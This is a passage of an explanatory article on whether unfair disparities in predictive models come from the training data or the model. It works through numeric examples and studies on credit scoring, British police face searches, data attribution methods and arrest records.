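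This can happen simply because the model is trained to get as many answers right as possible. Suppose it can identify the cook's sex in half the pictures. In the other half, it is right most often if it always answers "woman", which is correct 67% of the time. It then labels about 16% of all the cooks as men, although 33% are. If it answered "man" for a random third of the unclear pictures, it would match the proportions in the data, but it would be right about only 56% of the unclear pictures. A bank can exaggerate a difference in the same way when it turns scores into decisions. If everyone in group A has a 9% risk of default and everyone in group B has an 11% risk, a cutoff of 10% accepts all of group A and refuses all of group B.

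These effects do start with uneven records. If two groups were the same size and followed the same patterns, pruning or noise would reduce accuracy about equally for both, so LeCun could fairly reply that better data would have helped. But the same uneven records can lead to a small disparity or a large one, depending on what the developers do with them.

### Choosing between equally accurate models

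Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the most accurate. Often several are about equally accurate yet treat people differently, a situation called model multiplicity (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, *Model Multiplicity*, 2022). Suppose a bank tests two models on two groups of 100 applicants, and 20 applicants in each group will later default.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
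| Defaulters caught, group A | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Defaulters caught, group B | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Good payers wrongly flagged, group A | 4 of 80 (5%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Good payers wrongly flagged, group B | 20 of 80 (25%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Right overall | 168 of 200 (84%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |

The bank can't choose between the models on accuracy. If it keeps Model 1 just because it was trained first, good payers in group B are five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as good payers in group A. The training data can't fully explain this gap, because Model 2 was trained on the same data. Some lawyers argue that companies have a duty to look for the less discriminatory model.

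The type of model also affects which people are rated high-risk. In the Chicago study, the high-risk groups produced by different types of model trained on the same people sometimes overlapped by only 65%, so about a third of the people one model rated high-risk would not have received that rating from the other.

How often a company can find a model as good as Model 2 depends on the task. If a team trains 100 models and picks the one with the smallest gap on a few hundred test cases, that small gap will be partly luck, so the team should check the model on new records before relying on it.

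### Face searches by the British police

A disparity can also depend on a setting chosen after the model is trained. British police can search the Police National Database for the face of an unknown suspect, using a picture from a security camera, for example. The software compares the picture with about 19 million custody photographs, gives each a similarity score, and lists the closest matches above a threshold. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, which came from the company Cognitec.

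The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the tests and published them in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used pictures of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets to search about 180,000 custody photographs. These were evenly divided between Asian, Black and White people and between men and women. When the person was in the database, the top match was right in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. The last four columns below show how many of these searches returned at least one false match.

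| Threshold | True matches found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

All five rows come from the same trained model and the same test pictures. At a threshold of 0.90, the software makes no false matches, so there is no disparity in them. But it misses more true matches. Among people who are in the database, it fails to find 13% of Black people, 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people.

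At 0.80, the false match rate is more than 130 times as high for Black people as for White people. That ratio is unreliable because White people account for roughly 1,600 of the searches, so their rate of 0.04% probably reflects a single false match. The difference between the rates is much better established, and it grows from about 5 percentage points at 0.80 to 39 at 0.70, even as the ratio falls to about 4. Black women were falsely matched far more often than Black men, whose rate at 0.80 was 0.4%.

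The Home Office says the setting police used finds over 99% of true matches, which in this test means a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Police had an incentive not to raise the threshold. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that in a 2023 test of an algorithm from another vendor, NEC, false matches increased at lower thresholds and a significant racial imbalance appeared.

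A false match harms the person whose photograph is in the database, not the unknown person police are looking for. The two usually belong to the same group, so the harm also depends on whom police search for. In a test with equal numbers of searches for each sex and ethnic group, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70. The National Physical Laboratory then reweighted the searches to match the people police arrest. Black women were about 1% of those arrested, and their share of the top false matches fell to 9%. Asian men were 7% of those arrested but 27% of the false matches, while White men were 69% of those arrested and 29% of the false matches. The laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can affect how false matches are distributed between groups more than the algorithm's own disparities do.

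Real searches may produce worse results than these tests. Most of the test pictures were clear and well posed, unlike many security camera images, and the real database is not balanced between groups. However, a trained operator and an investigating officer are both supposed to check every match and look for other evidence before police act on it.

These checks can fail. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes a man arrested after a face search. Thames Valley Police admitted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but said it was not racial profiling because officers had compared the images themselves. If the software produces more false matches for one group, officers have to catch more of that group's false matches to keep the number of wrongful arrests equal across groups.

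The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, complained in December 2025 that nobody had told it about the problem earlier. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells such software, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That figure does not show how many matches were right. The inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some officers relied on possible matches without enough checks. Police also failed to record some uses of the software, which makes it harder to find out why someone became a suspect.

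### Why a new vendor doesn't isolate the model

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. In a separate test by the National Physical Laboratory, the algorithm had settings that combined high accuracy with no significant differences between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). This is good news if police use those settings, but a test with a few hundred people can miss a small difference.

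A different model did better than Cognitec's on the same task, but this doesn't show that Cognitec's model was at fault. A new vendor brings a different network, training photographs and labels, and its developers may have trained the model for longer or with a different objective. Any of these could explain the improvement. The thresholds can't be carried over either, because a score of 0.80 from one company's software isn't equivalent to 0.80 from another's. The two tests also used similar but not identical data, so part of the difference could come from the test itself.

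Comparing versions of the same vendor's software wouldn't show whether the model adds bias either. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec says that its upgrades since then have greatly reduced bias, but an upgrade can change the training photographs as well as the network. To separate the two effects, somebody would have to train the old network on the new photographs and the new network on the old ones, then test all the versions on the same faces.

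## How can the effects of data and model be measured separately?

Researchers can separate the two effects by changing one component of a system, keeping the rest fixed, then retraining the model and measuring the disparity again. Much of the evidence so far comes from such experiments. Obermeyer's team changed only the hospital algorithm's label, while in the pruning experiments, only the network changed. Ceccon and colleagues corrupted a group's labels in some runs and removed the group in others, and concluded that fairness research overemphasises under-representation.

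Suppose a bank's model wrongly flags 25% of good payers in group B and 10% in group A, a gap of 15 percentage points. The bank suspects that its records show some of group B's repaid loans as defaults. It corrects those labels, trains the same type of model on the same variables, and tests the old and new versions on the same correctly labelled applicants. If the gap falls to 6 points, the wrong labels accounted for 9 of the 15.

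That figure holds only for this type of model. Another type might have reproduced less of the error in the labels, and when causes interact, there may be no single right way to divide the effect between them. Chance also affects the result, because many training methods start from random numbers or shuffle the records. The bank should therefore train each version perhaps 20 times. If the old version's gap ranges from 13 to 17 points and the new one's from 4 to 8, the correction made a real difference.

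An experiment like this requires the training data and the means to retrain the model, which outsiders rarely have. It also tests only the components that the experimenters thought to change.

### Noise, statistical bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a more systematic approach. They divide a model's error for each group into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available variables. Statistical bias is the extra error that the model makes on average, over many random samples of training data, because it can't fit the pattern. Variance is the error that comes from the luck of one particular sample. The gap between two groups is then

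gap = difference in noise + difference in statistical bias + difference in variance.

For example, a bank predicts applicants' incomes and measures its error by squaring each mistake (in thousands of dollars) and averaging the results. In group A, even the best rule typically misses by $10,000, which gives a squared error of 100. In group B, where more people have irregular earnings, it misses by $20,000. The bank's model is right on average for group A but $10,000 too high for everyone in group B. Its predictions also shift from one training sample to the next, by about $3,000 in group A and $7,000 in group B.

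| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Difference | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100 | 400 | 300 | New variables |
| Statistical bias | 0 | 100 | 100 | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 9 | 49 | 40 | More training cases |
| Total | 109 | 549 | 440 | |

More records of the same kind could remove at most 40 of the 440. A more flexible model could remove another 100, though flexible models usually have more variance, so the bank might need more records as well. The remaining 300 would persist even with unlimited records and a perfect model. To reduce that number, the bank needs new information about its applicants, such as how their earnings varied over several years.

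For yes-or-no predictions, the formula needs weights because mistakes can cancel out. If an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, the best guess is that she will repay. A model that predicts default will still be right 30% of the time, so noise lowers the model's error in such cases.

Chen and colleagues also proved that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors for both without new information or avoidable mistakes. Without new information, the bank in the example could close the last 300 only by making worse predictions for group A. They say most methods for making models fairer do something like this, which is hard to defend in a hospital, where a worse prediction may harm a patient.

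Experiments in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), some using the COMPAS data, support this preference for new information. The researchers added up two kinds of disparity, miscalibration and differences in average scores among people with the same outcome. As they gave the models more variables, accuracy rose and the total fell. Standard fairness methods tended to reduce one disparity while increasing another, and they raised the total.

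In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) use a different calculation to separate the effects of data and model. They calculate the highest accuracy any model could reach while keeping disparities within a chosen limit, assuming perfect knowledge of the data distribution. If that maximum is 82% and a bank's model reaches 80% under the same limit, a better model could gain at most 2 points, and any further gain would require different data. On commonly used tabular test datasets, existing fairness methods were already good at removing the discrimination that comes from model development, but when values were missing, much remained to be done about the discrimination that comes from the data.

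Both calculations take the recorded outcomes as correct, so neither can detect label error.

### Why noise is hard to estimate

Variance is the easiest part to estimate. A team trains the model on many random samples of its records and sees how much the predictions change. Noise is much harder to estimate because it is the error of a perfect model, which nobody has. A bank could count how often applicants with identical files have different outcomes, but with 100 variables, hardly any two files are identical. The bank has to compare similar applicants instead, and the estimate then depends on how it measures similarity.

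Another approach is to see how the error falls as the training data grow. For many methods, the error for a group with n training cases roughly follows the curve

error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where α, β and δ are numbers fitted to the results. The first term shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. The floor, δ, consists of noise and any statistical bias that more cases won't remove.

Suppose the floor is 10% in both groups and β is 0.5, but α is 1 in group A and 3 in group B. With 1,000 cases from each group, the errors are 13.2% and 19.5%, a gap of 6.3 points. The gap falls to 2 points with 10,000 cases and to 0.6 with 100,000. If group B's floor were 15%, the gap would never fall below 5 points. However, at realistic sample sizes, the first term can make the floor hard to detect, so a small error in the fitted curve may produce a large error in δ.

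Comparing two models on the same data avoids this problem. Noise is the same for both and cancels out, so any difference between the two models' gaps between groups must come from statistical bias or variance. The comparison shows which model treats the groups more equally, but not how much of the remaining gap a better model could remove.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried their approach on three prediction tasks. In the first, they used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They left sex out of the variables and used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model missed 45% of the women and 39% of the men who earned that much. It wrongly predicted high earnings for 3% of the women and 11% of the men who earned less.

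When the researchers increased the training data from 1,000 cases to 10,000, the gap in false negative rates fell by 40%. They estimated from the fitted curves that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. The gap in false positive rates was already no larger than that, so more cases would narrow only the gap in false negative rates.

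All three methods of estimating noise, or unavoidable error, put it higher for men than for women, but their estimates varied widely. One put men's noise between 10% and 19%, while another put it at 4% or less. The direction of the difference is therefore better established than how much of the gap it explains.

To find new variables that might help, the researchers looked for the groups with the largest gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%. This may be because "manager" covers very different jobs for men and women. If so, splitting the category more finely could help.

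This income data also has a faulty label, which the analysis could not have revealed. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2021) that the label reports household income for married people. The data contain more married men than married women, so the error makes men look richer.

For the second task, Chen and colleagues used doctors' and nurses' notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston to predict who would die in hospital. The model's error differed between ethnic groups, but group size did not explain the differences. White patients were 71% of the total, yet the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who were about 3%. Death rates were not a sufficient explanation either, because the model's errors were very different for Hispanic and Black patients, who died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%).

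More training data narrowed some of the gaps. Among cancer patients, however, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and adding cases did not reduce them for every group. The researchers recommended collecting more information about these patients, such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history, but did not test whether this would work. The 12% rate, for Hispanic patients with cancer, is probably based on few people, because the whole dataset included only 832 Hispanic patients.

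The third task was to predict the star rating of a book from the text of a review, using 13,244 reviews from the website Goodreads. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the average squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. Using more words as variables reduced the error but not the gap. But when the researchers kept 1,939 reviews of men's books and increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's.

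The fitted curves gave floors of 0.0013 for women's books and 0.0011 for men's, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that noise barely differed between the two. But taken literally, floors this low mean that a perfect model could predict almost every rating from the words alone. This is implausible because two readers can write similar reviews and give different ratings. The experiment that added reviews is better evidence that scarcity caused the gap.

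### American mortgages

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the same kind of question on a much larger scale, with the credit reports of 50 million anonymous American consumers from 2009 to 2017, linked to property records and marketing data. They used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and counted the bottom quarter of mortgage applicants by estimated income as low-income.

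VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default less well for minority and low-income applicants. Its AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower than the 0.863 for other applicants. For low-income applicants it was 0.787, 9% lower than the 0.868 for those with higher incomes.

To calculate these figures, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the rejected applicants were. A person without a mortgage can't default on one, so they looked at the applicants' other debts. About 90% of rejected applicants had another credit product, such as a credit card or car loan. Blattner and Nelson counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on a card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying.

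This proxy label was checked on approved applicants, for whom repayment of both the mortgage and other debts could be observed. Among people who fell 90 days behind on another debt, 42% also fell behind on their mortgage. But only 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgage had also fallen 90 days behind on another debt. The proxy is informative but far from perfect, and it could distort the comparison if it is more accurate for one group than another.

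Their second method uses the timing of bank examinations. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators regularly examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. The extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly rejected. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and has 3 extra defaults, the default rate among these borderline applicants is 30%.

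| Default rate on refinancing loans | Borderline applicants | All approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Non-minority | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| Low-income | 13.8% | 6.7% |
| Higher-income | 4.3% | 3.8% |

Borderline minority and non-minority applicants defaulted at similar rates, so these rates give no sign that banks demanded more of minority applicants. The difference between the columns also shows how much lenders know about applicants' risk. If they chose borrowers at random, the borderline applicants would be no riskier than the rest. Blattner and Nelson used these rates, along with credit scores and approval rates, to estimate the risk of all applicants. They had to assume that risk follows a bell curve within each group, because the inspections provide no data on people far below the threshold. The result for low-income applicants is less reliable, because inspections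 had a weaker effect on lending to them.

The two methods gave similar answers. In the second, the AUC gap was 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income ones.

#### Changing the scoring model

Blattner and Nelson then tested whether a different model would close the gap. They trained their own models on data from 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables. XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier trees, gave the best predictions.

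| How they trained the model | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression for everyone | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| XGBoost for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Separate XGBoost models for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| XGBoost with the groups reweighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost helped minority applicants by more than the size of the gap, but it helped everyone else about as much. Separate models and reweighting changed almost nothing.

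Separate models would have helped if the same variable meant different things in different groups, as x did for the bank's two groups of borrowers. But here, the models for each group relied on similar variables in similar ways. A less likely explanation is that the shared XGBoost model detected group membership and already treated the groups differently. Separate models didn't help even with a simple logistic regression, which is worse at detecting group membership.

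#### What the credit files explain

Since the model made so little difference, the researchers examined the applicants' credit files. They sorted applicants into nine types by the length and variety of their credit history and whether they had missed payments. Scores work poorly for people with short histories or past defaults, and minority applicants more often have such files. Among minority applicants, 24% had a thin file with a serious default, compared with 11% of others, and the AUC for these files was below 0.7. A long, clean history that included a mortgage was much easier to score, and 25% of non-minority applicants had one, compared with 11% of minority applicants.

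This difference in the mix of files accounted for 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones. The rest of the gap is between people with the same type of file. The experiments with different models suggest that the model is responsible for little of either part, so the split does not separate the effect of the data from that of the model. The split is also rough, because it depends on how the researchers defined the nine types of file. Finer types might explain more of the gap.

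The residual was largest among people with no record of missed payments. For thin files without a default, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. For thin files with a serious default, the gap was much smaller (0.688 versus 0.665). So the groups differ most in how well the scores predict a first default.

One possible reason is that some people had already missed payments to lenders that don't report to the main credit bureaus, such as payday lenders. Blattner and Nelson added data on payday loans to their models, but the gap did not shrink. Another possible reason is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, so their first default more often follows a shock that no credit file could predict. The researchers found some evidence for this but could not establish it. If this explanation is right, better records of past borrowing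 would do less to narrow this half of the gap.

#### What equal precision would change

A noisy score can hurt an applicant even if it is right on average. Suppose a lender rates creditworthiness from 0 to 100 and approves anyone whose true rating it expects to be above 68. An applicant scores 80, and the average in her group is 60. If the lender gives equal weight to her score and the group average, it expects her true rating to be 70 and approves her. If the score is noisier and the lender gives it half as much weight as the average, it expects 66.7 and rejects her.

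Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. They then simulated a market in which scores were as precise for minority applicants as for everybody else, leaving actual risk unchanged. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, which cut the gap in approval rates from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1.

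According to the study's summary, equal precision could reduce disparities in approval for disadvantaged groups by about half. For low-income applicants, however, the gap in approval rates fell only from 17.8 to 17.0 percentage points. More precise scores showed that lenders had approved some low-income applicants who were too risky, and rejecting them offset most of the new approvals.

The simulation also doesn't show how to make the scores more precise, and a different scoring method is unlikely to do so. Blattner and Nelson warn of a cycle in which people who can't get credit have thin credit files, thin files produce noisy scores, and noisy scores make it harder to get credit.

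### Tracing a disparity to particular records

A disparity can sometimes be divided into parts without retraining the model. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) does this for models that add up points for each variable. If a bank's model deducts 2 points for belonging to group B and gives 1 point per $1,000 of income, and group B earns $5,000 less on average, the average scores differ by 7 points. Of these, 2 come directly from group membership and 5 indirectly through income. This shows how much each variable contributes to the disparity, but not whether the recorded incomes are wrong or the model gives income too much weight.

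Other methods look for the training cases behind a disparity. The most direct way is to remove a case, retrain the model and see how the disparity changes. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers in group A defaulted and 3 of 10 in group B, and the model predicts each group's default rate. The gap is 10 points. Removing one defaulter from group B lowers that group's rate to 2 in 9, or 22%, and the gap to about 2 points. Removing one from group A instead widens the gap slightly.

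With a million cases, this would mean training a million models. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains the usual shortcut. An influence function estimates what would happen to the trained model if one case counted slightly more, using calculus instead of retraining. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) extends this to disparities:

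influence of a case on the disparity = (change in the disparity per change in the model) × (change in the model per change in the case's weight).

A similar formula estimates the effect of changing a record's label, so a team can check the most influential records first. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) constructs versions of the training data with changed labels to show whether biased labels could have affected the prediction for one person.

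Removing one record at a time can miss the effect of duplicates. If either of two identical records is enough to create a 10-point gap, removing one changes nothing, so both appear harmless. Data Shapley values solve this by averaging a record's effect over every order in which the records could be added to the training data. Whichever of the two duplicates comes first adds 10 points and the other adds none, so each gets a value of 5. The method comes from game theory, where it was a way to divide a shared payoff fairly among players, as *FairSHAP* (2025) explains. Even 10 records can be added in over 3.6 million orders, so researchers have to estimate the values for real datasets.

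#### What removing the records achieved

Pradhan and colleagues built a system, Gopher, that looks for groups of similar training cases. It measures a group's responsibility as the share of the disparity that disappears when the model is trained without it:

responsibility = (disparity before − disparity after) / disparity before.

One test used data on 1,000 German bank customers and a model that rated people aged 45 or over as good credit risks more often than younger people. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training cases, and removing them reduced the disparity by 55%. Removing older men who had repaid all their loans on time, another 6% of cases, reduced it by 36%.

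Pradhan and colleagues suggest checking such records for errors. Most of the older customers in these groups were labelled good risks, and those labels may be correct. If older customers did repay more often, removing their records would keep the model from learning a real difference. A high responsibility score means only that the disparity depends on a record, so somebody still has to check whether the record is wrong.

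Gopher can also suggest editing records instead of deleting them. For the older women, the best edit it found changed their records to those of younger men, which reduced the disparity by 42%. The edited records would be false even if the originals were accurate.

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) removed individual images from a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained a network to classify each person as young or old. The training set had 40,000 photographs of old men and young women but 10,000 of young men and old women, so the network learned to use sex as a clue to age. Its accuracy was 56.7% in the group where it performed worst.

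The researchers estimated how much each training photograph helped or harmed accuracy in each group, then removed those that harmed the groups with low accuracy. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 75.6% after about 10,000 photographs were removed. Making the groups equal in size would have required removing 30,000. Many photographs from the most harmful categories, such as "young" people with grey hair, had wrong labels, so in this case the method did help find faulty records.

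This success does not prove that the photographs alone caused the problem, because changing the training objective helped almost as much. Another method, GroupDRO, kept all the photographs but focused training on the group with the largest error, which raised accuracy in the worst group to 74.8%.

#### How reliable the tracing is

Pradhan and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining the models. For simple models, their better method came close to the true effect of removing a group of cases, with a fraction of the computation. For a neural network with just 10 nodes in its middle layer, it greatly underestimated the effect. Adding up the influence of individual cases was even less accurate, because the effects of similar cases overlap. Gopher's ranking of its findings also favoured small groups. The income data had recorded married people's household income as their own. Removing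 all married people, about 47% of the cases, eliminated almost the whole disparity between men and women, but this did not appear among Gopher's top explanations.

Recent work has concentrated on the role of chance in training. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that training on the same data can produce different models, depending on the random starting point and the order of the cases. Standard tracing methods don't properly account for this. *f-INE* (2025) tested three common methods, including influence functions and the one that Jain and colleagues used, and found that their scores changed considerably when the training data were in a different order. A record may therefore seem to cause a disparity in one training run but not in another.

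Both papers propose estimating how a case affects the whole range of models that training could produce. The estimates can also change when the training data change slightly, so *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the single figure for each case with a range guaranteed to hold for all sufficiently similar datasets. If the range includes zero, the team can't tell whether the case increases or reduces the disparity.

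For now, these methods are most safely used to shortlist training records for inspection. A team can then retrain the model several times without the records it finds faulty and compare the results with those from removing the same number of records at random. Tracing doesn't replace this test. According to *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how models develop during training, no theory yet predicts what changes to the data would produce a desired result, so developers still rely on trial and error.

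## When is it impossible to say which one is to blame?

Retraining a model with one part changed shows which part is to blame only when the parts act separately. Suppose a bank's model wrongly flags good payers in group B at a rate 12 percentage points higher than in group A. The bank collects better data and builds a better model, then measures the gap for each combination of old and new data and models.

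| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 12 points | 9 points |
| Better data | 10 points | 2 points |

Better data alone removes 2 points and a better model alone removes 3, but together they remove 10. If the bank changes the data first, the data gets credit for 2 points and the model for 8. If it changes the model first, the model gets credit for 3 points and the data for 7.

It can be impossible to say whether the data or the model is to blame when group B follows a pattern that the old model is too simple to fit, and the old data include too few members of the group to show that pattern clearly. Extra records barely improve the simple model. A more flexible model can fit the pattern, but with few records it also fits random variation in the sample.

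The bank could average the results from the two orders, which would attribute 4.5 points to the data and 5.5 to the model. Data Shapley values divide credit among individual records in the same way. But 5 of the 10 points disappear only when the bank changes both parts, and the average assigns half of those to each part. The four measurements give no reason to split them equally, so the equal split is only a convention. The bank doesn't need to divide the blame, since the table already shows that it should make both changes.

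Two causes can also overlap, so that removing either one eliminates the whole effect. In the applications to the public policy programme, unfair labels could give men an extra advantage of about 4.6 points because the model could detect gender. Fair labels would remove all of this extra advantage, and so would a model that couldn't detect gender. Each cause is therefore responsible for 100% of the effect, and the shares add up to 200%.

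### Interactions in real systems

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) provides a real example. The researchers trained models to link images to text, using collections of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion examples. Every model saw 100 billion examples in total, so those trained on the smaller collections saw the same examples repeatedly. The researchers tested the models on Dollar Street, which contains photographs from households at different income levels. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the income groups with the best and worst results.

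| Examples in the collection | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32.5 | 29.7 | 32.2 |
| 10 billion | 29.9 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| 100 billion | 29.0 | 30.4 | 32.1 |

More varied data narrowed the gap by 3.5 points in the small model but hardly changed it in the others. Switching from the small model and smallest collection to the medium model and largest collection would narrow the gap by 2.1 points. If the data were changed first, the data would seem to narrow the gap by 3.5 points and the model to widen it by 1.4. If the model were changed first, the model would seem to narrow the gap by 2.8 points and the data to widen it by 0.7. Whether the data seems to help therefore depends on the order, although differences of a point or less may be chance.

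With more than two causes, the number of possible interactions grows quickly. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) varied the decisions a team makes when it builds a model, which could have 511 separate effects, alone or in combination. It obtained 61,440 values of one fairness measure. They ran from 0 to 1, the measure's whole range, and differed widely even among models that performed about equally well. The combination of the cutoff and the way the team stratified its data (divided them so that each part had a similar mix of cases) explained over 30% of the variation, and neither decision alone can be blamed for that part.

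### Two explanations for the same arrests

A team that runs enough experiments will find interactions, but it may still not find a fault in the recorded outcome. Suppose police arrest 10% of group A and 5% of group B in a year, and everyone they arrest has committed an offence. At least two explanations fit these arrest rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal detection | 20% offend, police arrest 50% of them | 20% offend, police arrest 25% of them |
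| Unequal offending | 20% offend, police arrest 50% of them | 10% offend, police arrest 50% of them |

A model trained on the arrests will rate group A as twice as risky. This difference exists only in the data under the first explanation, but is real under the second. The arrest records are the same either way, so every model, test on held-back cases and retraining experiment will also give the same results either way. It is therefore impossible to tell from the arrest data alone which explanation is correct.

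Correcting the data based on a guess can make things worse. If a developer assumes unequal detection and adjusts both groups to 20%, but the groups actually offend at different rates, the tool will estimate group B's risk at twice its true level.

To tell which one is to blame, researchers need evidence from outside the police records. The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks people about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared victims' descriptions of offenders with FBI arrest figures for nonfatal violent crimes.

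| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders described by victims | 29% | 52% | 14% |
| Offenders in incidents reported to police | 35% | 48% | 13% |
| People arrested | 33% | 46% | 18% |

Black people were 13% of the population and heavily over-represented among those arrested, but their share of arrests did not differ significantly from their share of the offenders whom victims described. For violent crime nationwide, this counts against unequal detection as the main explanation of this over-representation. The Hispanic figures are less certain, partly because victims often couldn't tell whether an offender was Hispanic.

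A national average can hide large local differences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined violent crimes known to police in 16 states. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. Much of the gap came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar, but Memphis accounted for 51% of the simple assaults by Black offenders in Tennessee and only 5% of those by White offenders.

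A risk tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate reoffending in Memphis and make Black defendants there look safer than they were. A drug-crime tool could make them look more dangerous than they were. Fogliato and colleagues warn that police records alone can't correct such errors, because they omit unreported crimes and often lack the reason a reported crime led to no arrest.

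Two years later, several of the same researchers combined police records with the victim survey. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) uses the survey to estimate how often victims report each kind of violent crime. If victims report half of a given kind of crime, each one in the police records counts as two. By this method, the records contained 44% of violent crimes by white offenders and 48% of those by Black offenders. Of all violent crimes, reported or not, 21% of those by white offenders and 17% of those by Black offenders led to arrest, but the margins of error were larger than the difference. After the researchers accounted for the circumstances of each crime, the gap nearly disappeared for assaults and sex offences. For robbery, white offenders were still more likely to be arrested.

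These estimates assume that victims in the survey report crimes at the same rate as similar victims in the areas the police records cover. The study also excluded property crimes, because victims often don't see who committed them. Drug offences usually have no victim to interview.

### What outside evidence does to a risk score

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) included drug offences and driving under the influence. The researchers used arrest records from Harris County, Texas, to calculate the scores that four risk tools would give to 10,000 people. They compared Black and White people of the same sex and similar age whose arrest records were similar. Black people's scores were higher by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range, which looks like a small disparity.

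Comparing people with the same number of arrests can hide unequal detection. Suppose police arrest one man for 10% of his drug offences and another for 5%. If both have two arrests, a tool that counts arrests gives them the same score, and the comparison shows no disparity. But the first man has committed 20 offences and the second 40. If both had committed 20, the first would have two arrests and the second one, so the first would get the higher score.

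To make the second kind of comparison, the researchers used the victim survey and a survey that asks people about their own drug use and driving. They estimated each group's offences by dividing its arrests by its arrest rate, then assigned the offences missing from the records to people in their sample. When they matched people on this estimated total, the gap between Black and White people's scores grew to between 4.5 and 11 points.

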